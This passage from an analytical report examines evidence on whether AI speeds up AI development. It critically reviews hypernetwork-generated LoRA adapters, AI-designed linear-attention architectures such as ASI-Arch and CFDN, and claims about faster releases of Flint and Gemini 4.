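At rank 16, A is a 16 × 4,096 matrix and B is a 4,096 × 16 matrix. Each holds 65,536 weights, so the adapter has 131,072, 0.78% as many as the original matrix. A condenses the layer's 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B spreads them over 4,096 outputs. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires more weights. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, points out that many tasks can share one large model because only the adapters differ.

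A generator therefore has 128 times fewer numbers to get right. It can also start from a working model, because an adapter full of zeros changes nothing, and learn improvements from there. A whole network with slightly wrong weights, by contrast, may produce nonsense. Most of the reordering problem also disappears, because every adapter attaches to the same base model, whose neurons stay in a fixed order. Only the 16 numbers in the middle can still swap places without changing B × A.

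*Text2Weight* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes even fewer weights. It produces only the last part of an image classifier, 16,384 weights, and the other weights stay fixed. Given the names of the categories, it wrote classifiers that averaged 73.6% accuracy on new tasks, compared with 64.0% for one general-purpose classifier. These tasks were new combinations of categories from the generator's training data.

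*Transformed Low-rank Adaptation via Tensor Decomposition and Its Applications to Text-to-image Models* (2025) argues that the weight changes large models need are unlikely to be low-rank, and that LoRA's small adapters approximate high-rank changes poorly.

### Adapters from descriptions and example questions

*Text-to-LoRA* (2025), by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, introduced a system of the same name that turns a short description of a task, such as solving maths word problems, into an adapter for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. An existing language model turns the description into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork turns that list into an adapter. According to the article *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, the team, from Sakana AI, used 479 training tasks with 128 worked examples each. During training, gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork to bring the adapted model's answers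 closer to the correct ones. The team also tried training the hypernetwork to copy finished adapters, but found that learning from the examples worked better on new tasks.

| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Average on 10 tests | Average on 8 of them |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| The task description in its prompt | 60.6% | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
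| A generated adapter | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| An adapter trained for each test | – | 75.8% |

Generated adapters did much better than prompting. They scored 11.9 points higher than the unadapted model, but a single ordinary adapter trained on all 479 tasks gained 10.5 points, so tailoring the adapter to the task description added 1.4. On the eight tests that allow the comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the task itself scored 1.9 points higher than the generated adapters.

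The hypernetwork also depends heavily on its training tasks. According to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, it performed better on new tasks that more closely resembled its training tasks, and vague descriptions hurt performance. Sakana AI says in its announcement of *Text-to-LoRA* that the hypernetwork can store hundreds of existing adapters, though it loses some information.

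In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced the description with a batch of questions from the new task, without their answers (128 questions for common-sense reasoning). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on several datasets and saved the adapters. They then trained the generator to turn questions from a dataset into that dataset's adapter, minimizing the average squared difference between the generated weights and the saved ones.

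The team reports gains of up to 30% over the saved adapters. These make a weak baseline, because they came from other datasets, and fine-tuning a model on one dataset can make it worse at another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the saved adapters averaged 13.5% and the generated one scored 44.9%, both worse than tossing a coin. Comparisons with the base model are more informative:

| Test | Saved adapters (average) | Base model | Generated adapter |
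|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 39.5% | 38.3% | 51.6% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 42.9% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| Math-Vision (maths with pictures) | 23.0% | 22.7% | 24.3% |

On GSM8K, most of the 23-point gain over the saved adapters only made up for damage from fine-tuning on other maths datasets. Liang and colleagues also list a gain from 32.3% to 64.1% on HumanEval, a programming test, but the generated adapter had ten attempts at each problem to reach 64.1%. With one attempt it scored 32.7%, so if the base model also had only one, the gain is just 0.4 points.

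The ARC-Challenge result is stronger. An ordinary adapter trained briefly for that test scored 40.7%, well below the generated adapter, though one trained for four times as long scored slightly above it. The base model had only half a billion weights, and some of the gain may come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. Liang and colleagues put the generator's speed advantage at 2,500 to 12,000 times, but this covers only the work for one new task and excludes training the saved adapters and the generator.

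The generator also needed to be trained on a variety of datasets. It beat the saved adapters by 12.1 points on one common-sense dataset after training on the other six, but did 1.4 points worse than them on five of the datasets after training on only the other two.

### Adapters from documents

A language model can answer questions about a document in its prompt, but it has to process the whole document and keep it in memory. Context distillation moves the information into the weights instead. One copy of the model answers questions with the document in front of it, and developers train a second copy to give the same answers without it. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, H, to do this in one step:

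minimise over H: KL( p(answer | question, document; θ), p(answer | question; θ + H(document)) )

Here θ stands for the base model's fixed weights and H(document) is the generated adapter. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and minimizing it trains the adapted model to behave as if it had just read the document.

On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On a test with much longer documents, it reached 86% after an update that took 0.2 seconds. Ordinary distillation with 25 practice questions reached 75% and took nearly eight minutes. Distillation reached 90% in 40 seconds when the researchers trained the model on the exact question they were about to ask.

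SHINE has a similar purpose but a different training method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, first trained their generator on 6 billion tokens of text. It had to write adapters that let the language model Qwen3-8B reproduce a passage, or complete one whose ending the generator hadn't seen. They then trained it on questions and answers. On short passages, the results were:

| Qwen3-8B with | Score (F1) | Preparation time |
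|---|---|---|
| No passage | 23.2 | none |
| Fine-tuning on five conversations about the passage | 33.0 | 29.3 seconds |
| A generated adapter | 55.6 | 0.3 seconds |
| The passage in its prompt | 69.4 | none |

The F1 score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer. The generated adapter easily beat this fairly light fine-tuning and gave about 70% of the benefit of including the passage in the prompt.

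Generated adapters can outscore a base model that has the document in its prompt. SHINE's adapters did so on three of nine other question sets, in one case by 60.2 to 48.7. That could be a new ability, but it could also be a difference in style, because SHINE was trained on question-and-answer datasets, which can teach a model to phrase its answers like the reference ones. Charakorn and colleagues found that an earlier generator, Generative Adapter, had high F1 scores because its answers were shorter, even though they were less accurate.

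### SEAL writes its own lessons but still trains

SEAL (Zweiger et al., 2025) lets a language model direct its own fine-tuning. Given a passage, the model writes study material about it, and for some tasks it also specifies how to run the update, such as which training settings to use. Ordinary gradient descent then updates the model's weights. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write material that leads to better answers after the update.

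Liu and colleagues compare several such methods on SQuAD questions, without the passages in the prompt:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 32.7 |
| Training on the passages | 36.0 |
| Training on the passages and the model's own study material | 50.6 |
| SEAL | 58.2 |
| Training on the passages and study material from GPT-4.1 | 59.4 |
| SHINE | 63.6 |

SHINE scores highest and needs no training on individual passages. But the comparison favours it, because SEAL had to fit 200 passages into one set of weights, while SHINE could write a separate adapter for each.

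SEAL is slower, but it comes closer to a feedback loop. Practice at writing study material raised the score by 7.6 points, almost to the level reached with material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The model had therefore become better at preparing its own updates. This is a narrow skill, though, and learning it required many rounds of training and testing with reinforcement learning.

### HY-WU writes an adapter for every picture

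Adapters can be large in absolute terms. *HY-WU (Part I)* (Tencent HY Team, 2026) used a generator with 8.11 billion weights to write 0.72 billion adapter weights for an 80-billion-weight model. The adapter has more than three times as many weights as RPG's largest whole network. The task was editing images from written instructions, such as dressing the person in one photograph in the clothes from another.

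HY-WU takes a picture and an editing instruction and generates a new adapter for that one edit. To train it, the team ran the base model with each generated adapter, measured the error in the edited picture, and used gradient descent to correct the generator. They didn't collect any finished adapters for this training.

Separate adapters help when edits conflict. Restoring an old photograph and making a new one look old require opposite changes. A single adapter trained on both did neither properly, while HY-WU could generate a different adapter for each. When the team swapped adapters between pictures, the benefit almost disappeared, so the benefit came from matching the adapter to the edit, not just from having more weights.

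The overall gain was small. Human judges preferred HY-WU's edits to those of the unadapted 80-billion-weight base model in 9.5% of cases, preferred the base model's in 3.5%, and saw no difference in the remaining 87%. With a weaker base model, they preferred HY-WU in 17.7% of cases and the base model in 4.8%. *HY-WU (Part I)* gives more prominence to win rates of 67% to 78% against other companies' open models, but most of that lead probably comes from the strong base model.

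HY-WU is good evidence that adapter generation works at the scale of a large model, but its generator has 11 times as many weights as the adapters it produces. At the same ratio, a generator for all 80 billion of the model's weights would need about 900 billion of its own, though one that works piece by piece might need fewer.

### How much time adapters could save

Replacing all of Olmo 3's post-training with generated adapters would have shortened its schedule by a factor of only 1.19. Even that overestimates the likely speedup, because the post-training included reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem, while these generators have replaced only short fine-tuning for a single task, document or picture.

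Adapters might save more time by helping AI agents with everyday research. *vSFT* (2026) mentions generators that put a code repository or an agent's skill into an adapter, and proposes an agent that repeatedly updates its weights in response to a supervisor's comments. A research agent could then keep a lab's code and the lessons of earlier experiments in its weights instead of rereading them for every task.

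A long prompt can already do much of this, and usually gives better answers, but an adapter uses less memory. In one Doc-to-LoRA test, answering a question about a text of 128,000 tokens took over 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the text in the prompt, and less than 0.05 gigabytes with an adapter. On fixed hardware, a lab could use the spare memory to run more agents at once. That would speed up generating ideas and writing code, but the experiments would still need their own chips.

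### Whether small updates could add up

Davidson points out that gains from post-training don't require retraining, so a lab could in principle keep improving one base model with successive updates. The small size of each adapter doesn't rule this out, because 256 adapters of rank 16 can together make any change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. But those adapters would contain 33.6 million weights, twice as many as the matrix, so a lab would save nothing by using them.

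Doc-to-LoRA already combines adapters in this way. It splits a long text into chunks, writes an adapter for each and adds up the changes:

total change = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃ + …

To test this, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text and asked the adapted model for it. The model almost always found the number in texts of up to 40 chunks, or about 40,000 tokens, even though the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. With more chunks, its accuracy gradually fell. At about 1,000 tokens per chunk, a trillion tokens of training text would need about a billion adapters, and the model would have to learn far more from each chunk than whether it contains a number.

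Results with real questions are weaker. Liu and colleagues built a version of SHINE that also joins adapters from successive chunks. On one set of questions about long texts, the model scored 32.7 with the adapters, 27.0 without the text, and 55.9 with the text in the prompt. The adapters therefore gave only about a fifth of the improvement that came from putting the text in the prompt. The team thinks more training would help.

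Updates can also interfere with each other. According to Liu and colleagues, methods like SEAL generally did best with about 200 passages, because fewer gave them too little data and many more made the model forget. HY-WU avoids the problem by generating a separate adapter for each edit, but its base model never improves. A lab that wanted a better base model would have to merge the updates into it and risk interference.

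Merging would also gradually turn the base model into one that the generator hadn't trained with, so the lab might have to retrain the generator from time to time. This needn't be a serious obstacle, because SHINE's generator learned from only 6 billion tokens in its main stage of training, whereas a large language model learns from trillions.

It is harder to see how generated adapters would give a model new abilities. Doc-to-LoRA learns to imitate how the base model responds when a document is in its prompt. Text-to-LoRA learns from worked examples, and Drag-and-Drop LLMs from adapters that people had already trained. Drag-and-Drop's generator surpassed both its base model and the adapters it learned from on ARC-Challenge, but on harder maths tests it gained less than two points over the base model. These generators were tested on question answering, maths, coding and image editing, but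 not on AI research. The results give little sign of a general ability that was missing from both the base model and the training material.

As with whole networks, generated adapters could improve the model more if a lab tested many of them and kept the best. Generating 1,000 adapters would take minutes, but testing whether they made the model a better researcher would take much longer, because the model would have to do some research with each one.

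## Are architectures designed by AI better, and do they work at larger scale?

AI-designed architectures have beaten good human designs in several studies, but by small margins and in models of at most 1.3 billion weights. Larger gains would matter a great deal, because an architecture that learns more from each token shortens the main training run. Generated weights and adapters haven't done that. It is hard to find out whether a design will work at full size without using a lot of compute. Small tests expose bad designs fairly well, but are much worse at identifying the best of the good ones.

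### Search before language models

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network, called a controller, to design others. The controller generated a layout, a program trained a network with that layout, and reinforcement learning adjusted the controller based on the network's accuracy. The method found networks that could compete with hand-designed ones, but it had to train every candidate separately and used 800 GPUs at once.

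Later methods avoided most of that training. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) explains that weight sharing trains a single oversized network that contains all the candidates as parts. The search then tests each candidate using the weights from that network, much as GHN-2 lets developers test a layout without training it. By 2019 one such method needed only four GPU-hours.

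Much of the success came from the list of options that people gave the search. Picking layouts at random from the same list often worked nearly as well. Jeong and colleagues also found this when they compared random search with an evolutionary method, and each method did better on three of six tasks. The choice of list mattered far more. On one image task, 160 random picks from a good list led to an error rate of 11%, while 1,000 random picks from an older list led to 69%.

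This helps to explain why hand-designed transformers prevailed. Most lists contained ways of arranging convolutions, the image-processing layers in networks like ResNet-50, so searching them could not have found the transformer, which human researchers introduced in 2017. Later attempts to improve the transformer also had a poor record. A 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, described in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), retested more than 40 changes in a model of about 220 million weights and found that most of the reported gains disappeared or were too small to tell from chance.

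### How ASI-Arch designs a network

Language models can write any architecture as code, so they don't have to choose from a fixed list. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this ability to build ASI-Arch, which they describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The system became known in July 2025 under the paper's first title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

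ASI-Arch looks for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per token. In DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-Arch started from, the memory is a matrix M that corrects its own errors:

new M = M + β × (v − Mk) × kᵀ

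Here k is a key computed from the current token, v is the value paired with that key, and Mk is the value the memory currently gives for k. β sets the size of the correction.

Three kinds of agent run the search. The researcher reads summaries of earlier results, along with notes on about 100 human papers, and writes a new design as working code. The engineer trains it, repairs the code if it crashes, and stops any design that trains less than half as fast as DeltaNet. The analyst compares the result with closely related designs and writes down what seems to have helped. The next proposal usually modifies one of the ten best designs so far, which the system ranks by a combined score:

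score = ⅓ × (gain in loss + gain on benchmarks + mark from a language-model judge)

The judge looks at qualities such as novelty, simplicity and efficiency. The search itself took about 10,000 GPU-hours and the whole project about 20,000.

| Stage | Model size | Training text | Designs tried | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million weights | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
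| First check | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | – |

The first version of the paper counted 106 successful designs instead of 105.

### How large the gains are

At 1.3 billion weights, the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Three of the other four finalists also beat Mamba2, one by only 0.1 points, and the remaining one scored below it.

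Xu and colleagues also list scores for the smaller models, which makes it possible to follow two of the finalists through all three sizes on the same seven tests:

| Gain over DeltaNet (points) | 20 million weights | 340 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +3.1 | +2.9 | +1.4 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.8 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

Both gains remained as the models grew from 340 million to 1.3 billion weights, but each shrank by roughly half or more. The largest models were also trained on much more text, so size may not be the only reason the gains shrank.

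The remaining gain comes partly from comparing models of the same size after training on the same number of tokens, rather than for the same hardware time. The five finalists processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the same hardware time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed much of the gap. The finalists' slightly better learning per token may therefore not shorten a training run.

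### The criticisms, and what has answered them

A common worry is that ASI-Arch chose its winners by their test results, which partly reflect luck. In the search stage, each model answered 500 questions from each test. An average over seven tests has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so if all 1,773 designs were equally good, the luckiest would still score nearly 3 points above the mean for all designs. The true figure is probably lower, because every design answered the same questions. Retesting the survivors at larger sizes removes most of this luck, but ASI-Arch used the same tests to guide every stage.

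Xu and colleagues therefore added six tests that the search had never used. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests the search had used and 0.29 on the new ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-weight transformer three times with different random seeds, its average score over 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. As a rough guide, this suggests that the best design's overall lead of 0.97 points is probably real, but that a gain of 0.29 is hard to distinguish from chance.

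The judge is another weak point. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a LessWrong post that the site's moderators labelled low quality, makes the fair objection that an eloquent explanation could earn a design a higher mark. The judge's mark also counted for more after about 900 experiments, because further gains in loss and benchmark scores then hardly moved the combined score. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage variety. The judge's marks may have led to wasted experiments, but they can't have produced the gains at 1.3 billion weights, because the later checks didn't depend on the judge alone.

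The boldest claim in the first version was a "scaling law for scientific discovery", based on the number of successful designs rising almost linearly with the number of experiments. The LessWrong post objects that this claim rests on one line on one graph. A more serious problem is that the line only counts the 105 designs that met a fixed standard, so it doesn't show whether later designs were better than earlier ones. A feedback loop would need each discovery to lead to a better one.

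The designs mostly recombine known parts, such as gates and short convolutions. When a language model traced the origins of the ideas in the 105 successful designs, it attributed 49% to the human papers, 45% to the system's own earlier experiments and under 7% to original invention. This suggests that the system depends heavily on what people have already worked out, though that doesn't make the designs less useful, since human researchers also build on known parts.

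Xu and colleagues repeated the search twice with another language model, for 120 designs each time, and reached final scores of 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. The search therefore behaves consistently, though these scores include the judge's marks. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 0.97-point gain, but it comes from the same lab and appears to describe the same search.

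### A better-controlled search in 2026

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, fixed several of these weaknesses. They gave every design the same amount of computation instead of the same number of tokens, and rejected any that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as their baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). They also started from a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and tried far fewer designs.

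Sixteen copies of the model worked as a team, each with a briefing on a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Each copy kept private notes and could read the results from all the others. A scheduler chose which copy would propose the next experiment, favouring those with recent successes but leaving some turns for those it had tested less. In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 designs, each with 150 million weights.

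The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), supplements DeltaNet's memory matrix M with a vector c, so the memory's output is roughly c + Mk. The vector holds information that is useful for every query, and the matrix holds what is specific to each one. When the output is wrong, CFDN corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error. An earlier version corrected the matrix first, which improved word prediction but worsened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent noticed this trade-off and reversed the order.

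At 1.3 billion weights, CFDN beat GDN2 and two other human designs in every category. It scored 54.5% on common-sense questions, compared with 52.7% for GDN2, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text was about 2% lower. This is stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's, because the designs were compared using equal computation and CFDN still won at nearly nine times the size.

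The way the team worked seems to have mattered. CFDN had a combined search score of 1.04, on a scale where GDN2 scores zero. A team without the briefings reached 0.54 in round 22 and never improved on it. But each setup had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck.

### Dividing the work with older search methods

Jeong and colleagues also found that language models design well at first and then stall. In their system, AgentNAS, a language model proposes and tests up to 160 complete networks. It then divides the best one into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight options for each, a job that people used to do. A conventional search then tries combinations of these options.

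AgentNAS, which designs architectures with a language model and then with conventional search, beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including classifying images, reading heart signals and working out who wrote a text. Most of the improvement came from the language model, which beat the published results on ten tasks by itself. On several tasks, switching to conventional search once the language model had stalled worked better than giving it more attempts. When the team repeated six tasks ten times each, conventional search clearly helped on three.

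Combining a language model with a conventional search makes sense, because the model can draw on the research literature, while the search is better at testing interactions among many small choices. But the method requires training hundreds of candidate architectures. Jeong and colleagues trained theirs on graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory, and didn't try large models or text generation.

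Other groups have tried to improve the AI that does the designing. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) had a language model write small image classifiers, then fine-tuned it on the best and most original ones. After 22 rounds, the average classifier's accuracy had risen from 28% to 49%. This is a feedback loop, because each round made the model better at designing classifiers in the next. The gains levelled off after about 18 rounds, and the accuracy figures are for classifiers trained on each image only once. Khalid and colleagues don't claim that the designs would beat human ones after full training.

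In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), Jain, Yadav and Kotian describe an agent that edits a training program, runs it for five minutes and uses reinforcement learning to learn from the result. They report that it beat a human-tuned starting point, random search and an agent that didn't learn this way, and that it kept improving for a week. These results deserve little weight. The paper describes fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic hasn't released, and gives the number of overnight experiments as about 300 in one place and 101 in another. Its best score after a week of experiments, 2.61 bits per byte of text (lower is better), is also strangely poor. A much smaller model in a similar study reached about 1.15 in a five-minute run on a slower chip.

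### Designs that move between molecules and English

In a similar study, *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) tested whether different kinds of data need different architectures. An agent designed models with about 8.6 million weights and trained each for five minutes on English text, proteins or drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. The 3,106 runs, including those for the comparison methods, cost about $250 in total.

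For English, architecture changes produced 81% of the improvement, and better training settings produced the rest. For the drug-like molecules, an agent that could change only the training settings did better than one that could also change the architecture. The second agent apparently wasted experiments on an architecture that was already good enough.

The agent arrived at different architectures for different data, but all 41 of the changes that Wijaya tested worked almost as well on other data, with a performance loss of less than 1%. The differences seem to reflect which ideas the agent happened to try first. Several of the most useful changes, such as gated layers, were already common in language models. These results suggest that a design can be reused on new data, but they don't show whether it would work in a larger model.

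### How often small tests pick the right design

Even training the same small models for longer can change how they rank. Wijaya trained 20 designs for five minutes and for two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With that correlation, a design that beat another after five minutes would still beat it after two hours about seven times in ten.

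Among the ASI-Arch designs that passed the 340-million-weight check, published benchmark scores at 20 million weights barely predicted which would do best at the larger size. The ten designs with the best scores at the small size averaged 43.5% at the larger one, and the ten with the worst averaged 43.4%. The best design at 340 million weights had ranked behind about two thirds of the others in the small test. Training loss was a better predictor. The ten designs with the lowest loss at the small size averaged a loss of 3.425 at the larger one, compared with 3.448 for the ten with the highest. These comparisons leave out all the designs that failed, which small tests may have correctly rejected.

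Liu and colleagues took only one of their 63 designs to the larger size, so they can't show whether another would have overtaken it. But they trained the three human designs at both sizes too:

| Design | LAMBADA perplexity, 150M → 1.3B | Retrieval score, 150M → 1.3B | Common sense, 150M → 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 → 12.0 | 16.9% → 55.0% | 42.9% → 53.7% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 56.6 → 11.7 | 22.0% → 59.1% | 41.9% → 53.9% |
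| GDN2 | 54.7 → 11.2 | 25.8% → 66.9% | 43.6% → 52.7% |
| CFDN | 52.3 → 11.0 | 29.8% → 67.3% | 43.3% → 54.5% |

The designs' ranking stayed the same on retrieval and on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, but the three human designs reversed order on common sense. CFDN's lead over GDN2 in retrieval shrank from 4 points to 0.4, while its small deficit in common sense became a lead of almost 2 points.

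Zhao and colleagues ran the most careful test, though people had proposed most of the changes they tested. They trained 19 modified transformers, each with 1.2 billion weights, under identical conditions. Six looked better than the standard model, but only two of the gains were convincing after correcting for the number of changes tested. One was from HybridNorm, but its training broke down every time at 3 billion weights. The other was from Softpick, which changes how attention ignores irrelevant tokens, and it kept its advantage.

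Every modified model that finished training at 3 billion weights stayed on the same side of the baseline as at 1.2 billion. But among the seven that had scored above the baseline, the correlation between the rankings at the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models. The top performer at 3 billion weights was a combination whose gain at 1.2 billion had been too small to be significant, so a strict screening rule would have rejected it.

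Low loss isn't a reliable guide to ability either. One model that replaced the usual attention formula had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the tests. Developers who rely on loss because it carries over better between model sizes could miss a serious drop in ability.

This limits how much testing ideas in tiny models can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Thousands of small runs can narrow down the candidates, but a lab then has to train several of the remaining ones at a larger size.

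### What a confirmed winner costs

ASI-Arch used 20,000 GPU-hours to find four designs that beat the best human design in the comparison at 1.3 billion weights, or 5,000 GPU-hours per design. Liu and colleagues found one such design. Their 63 small training runs together used about as much computation as one run at 1.3 billion weights, based on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The search and the final check therefore took the equivalent of about two such runs.

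Zhao and colleagues needed more computing time, although people had already supplied the ideas. Each run at 1.2 billion weights took eight chips about 16 hours, and each run at 3 billion took 16 chips about three days. The total was nearly 15,000 chip-hours, including repeats but not failed runs, and more than three quarters of it went to the 3-billion-weight models. This produced one change that passed the strict test and still worked at 3 billion weights.

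These amounts of compute are small for a large lab. Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 1.15 million GPU-hours, so an architecture that reduced that by 2% would save at least as much compute as ASI-Arch used in total. The checks would not delay a new model by much either, because a lab can test many candidates in parallel and have results for models with 3 billion weights within days.

The computing needed rises steeply from there. A full test at 32 billion weights would use as much computing as the training run the lab hopes to shorten. A lab would therefore stop at some smaller size and accept the risk that the results won't hold at full size. HybridNorm's training broke down within the first 3,500 steps, so the failure wasted fairly little computing. An architecture that trains smoothly but turns out slightly worse could waste months before anyone noticed.

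### Machine-found parts in large models

Large language models already use some products of automated search, but these are single formulas rather than whole architectures. The Swish function, found by an automated search at Google in 2017, is part of SwiGLU, a type of layer in Llama and many similar models. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. Primer, a later automated search at Google, produced a simpler function called ReLU². In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ReLU² gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights, which wasn't enough to pass their strict test.

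Newer searches are more ambitious. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents design foundation models that depart from the standard transformer. But no published test of ASI-Arch's designs or CFDN went above 1.3 billion weights, about a twenty-fifth the size of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. The leading labs say little about their architectures, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether any lab already uses an AI-designed one.

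## Has automated development shortened the time between models?

AI systems have sped up some of the work that goes into a new model, mainly coding and well-defined experiments. It is much harder to show that the next model arrives sooner as a result. The labs that report faster development have also been buying more chips, and they rarely publish a comparison with what the same people would have achieved without automation.

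### Flint, built in under four months

In October 2026 the startup Recursive Superintelligence released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and AI agents built it from scratch in under four months. The company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, writes the code to test them, runs the experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. Recursive says the system helped with nearly every part of the work, so Flint is a rare public example of automation across a whole development cycle.

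Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. It has 40 billion weights but uses only 2.5 billion per token. The Eureka Machine started from a layout with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and tried different widths and arrangements of experts. The aim was to make the model fast on a laptop, but having a sixth fewer active weights should also cut the computation per token in training by about a sixth. Recursive chose the layout with the best projected mix of speed and coding ability. Such projections from early tests can be wrong about which design is best, as ASI-Arch's results showed.

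After the main training run, the Eureka Machine looked for ways to store Flint's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that this shrank the model by 71%, which would take it from about 80 gigabytes to 23. Rounding weights this coarsely damages a model, so developers usually train it a little more to repair it. The Eureka Machine had the compressed model train on answers it had written in advance, with the 16-bit version as its teacher. This took nearly half as many training steps as Recursive's baseline method, and the result scored within 0.7 points of the original. The saving is real, but it applies to a repair stage after the main run and leaves out the time spent finding the method and writing the practice answers.

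Finally, the Eureka Machine wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Nvidia says these kernels made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark machines. The speedup is useful to customers but doesn't shorten Flint's development.

Recursive says little about what the people on the team did. They seem to have set the goal and chosen the target benchmarks, but "helped develop nearly every part" could mean anything from running the project to suggesting a few settings. The announcement also doesn't give the size of the team or the number of chips.

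Four months isn't obviously fast for a model like Flint. It needs about a thirteenth as much computation per token as Olmo 3, which uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token. Olmo 3's pretraining took 47 days. With the same amount of text and the same cluster running as efficiently, Flint's would take about four days. Most of Flint's four months may have gone on other work, where automation could have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

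To find out, Recursive could have two similar teams build the same model with the same chips, with only one team using the Eureka Machine. That would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to randomly assign individual problems either to the Eureka Machine or to people with ordinary coding tools, and record how many days and GPU-hours each solution took. The compression result comes closest to this because Recursive compared it with a baseline, but Recursive counted training steps, not days.

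### Four Gemini models in five weeks

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was behind the lab's recent leap in ability and its faster releases. But in the interview's Arabic edition, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), he also said that nothing big had suddenly changed. He said the lab had decided what to invest in six or seven months earlier, and those investments had gradually produced results.

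The four models are also versions of a single generation, tuned for different balances of speed and depth, so releasing them within five weeks doesn't mean Google completed four development cycles in that time. Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 in October 2026, so the gap between these numbered generations has stayed at about eleven months. Automation hasn't visibly shortened this interval, although version numbers are partly a marketing decision and Gemini 4 may be a bigger step than Gemini 3 was.

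On DeepMind's podcast, Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents control part of the computing power for work on the next Gemini model and use it to plan and evaluate their own experiments. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the lab hasn't disclosed how large that part is. *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also described each Gemini generation as a hand-built one-off. He said full recursive self-improvement was still some way off.

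The apparent conflict with the *Financial Times* interview comes from two meanings of "recursive self-improvement". ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out that some labs use the term for any help that AI gives in making a better model, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. Google has only the first. According to its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, 91% of code changes in September had roughly 75% AI involvement, up from 44% in April, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

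Google has also reported a small reduction in training time itself. In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and improve programs. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. A 1% cut saves less than a day in a three-month run. DeepMind also said that AlphaEvolve cut the time engineers spend optimising a kernel from months to days, a much larger saving than the one in training time.

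### Tests of automated post-training

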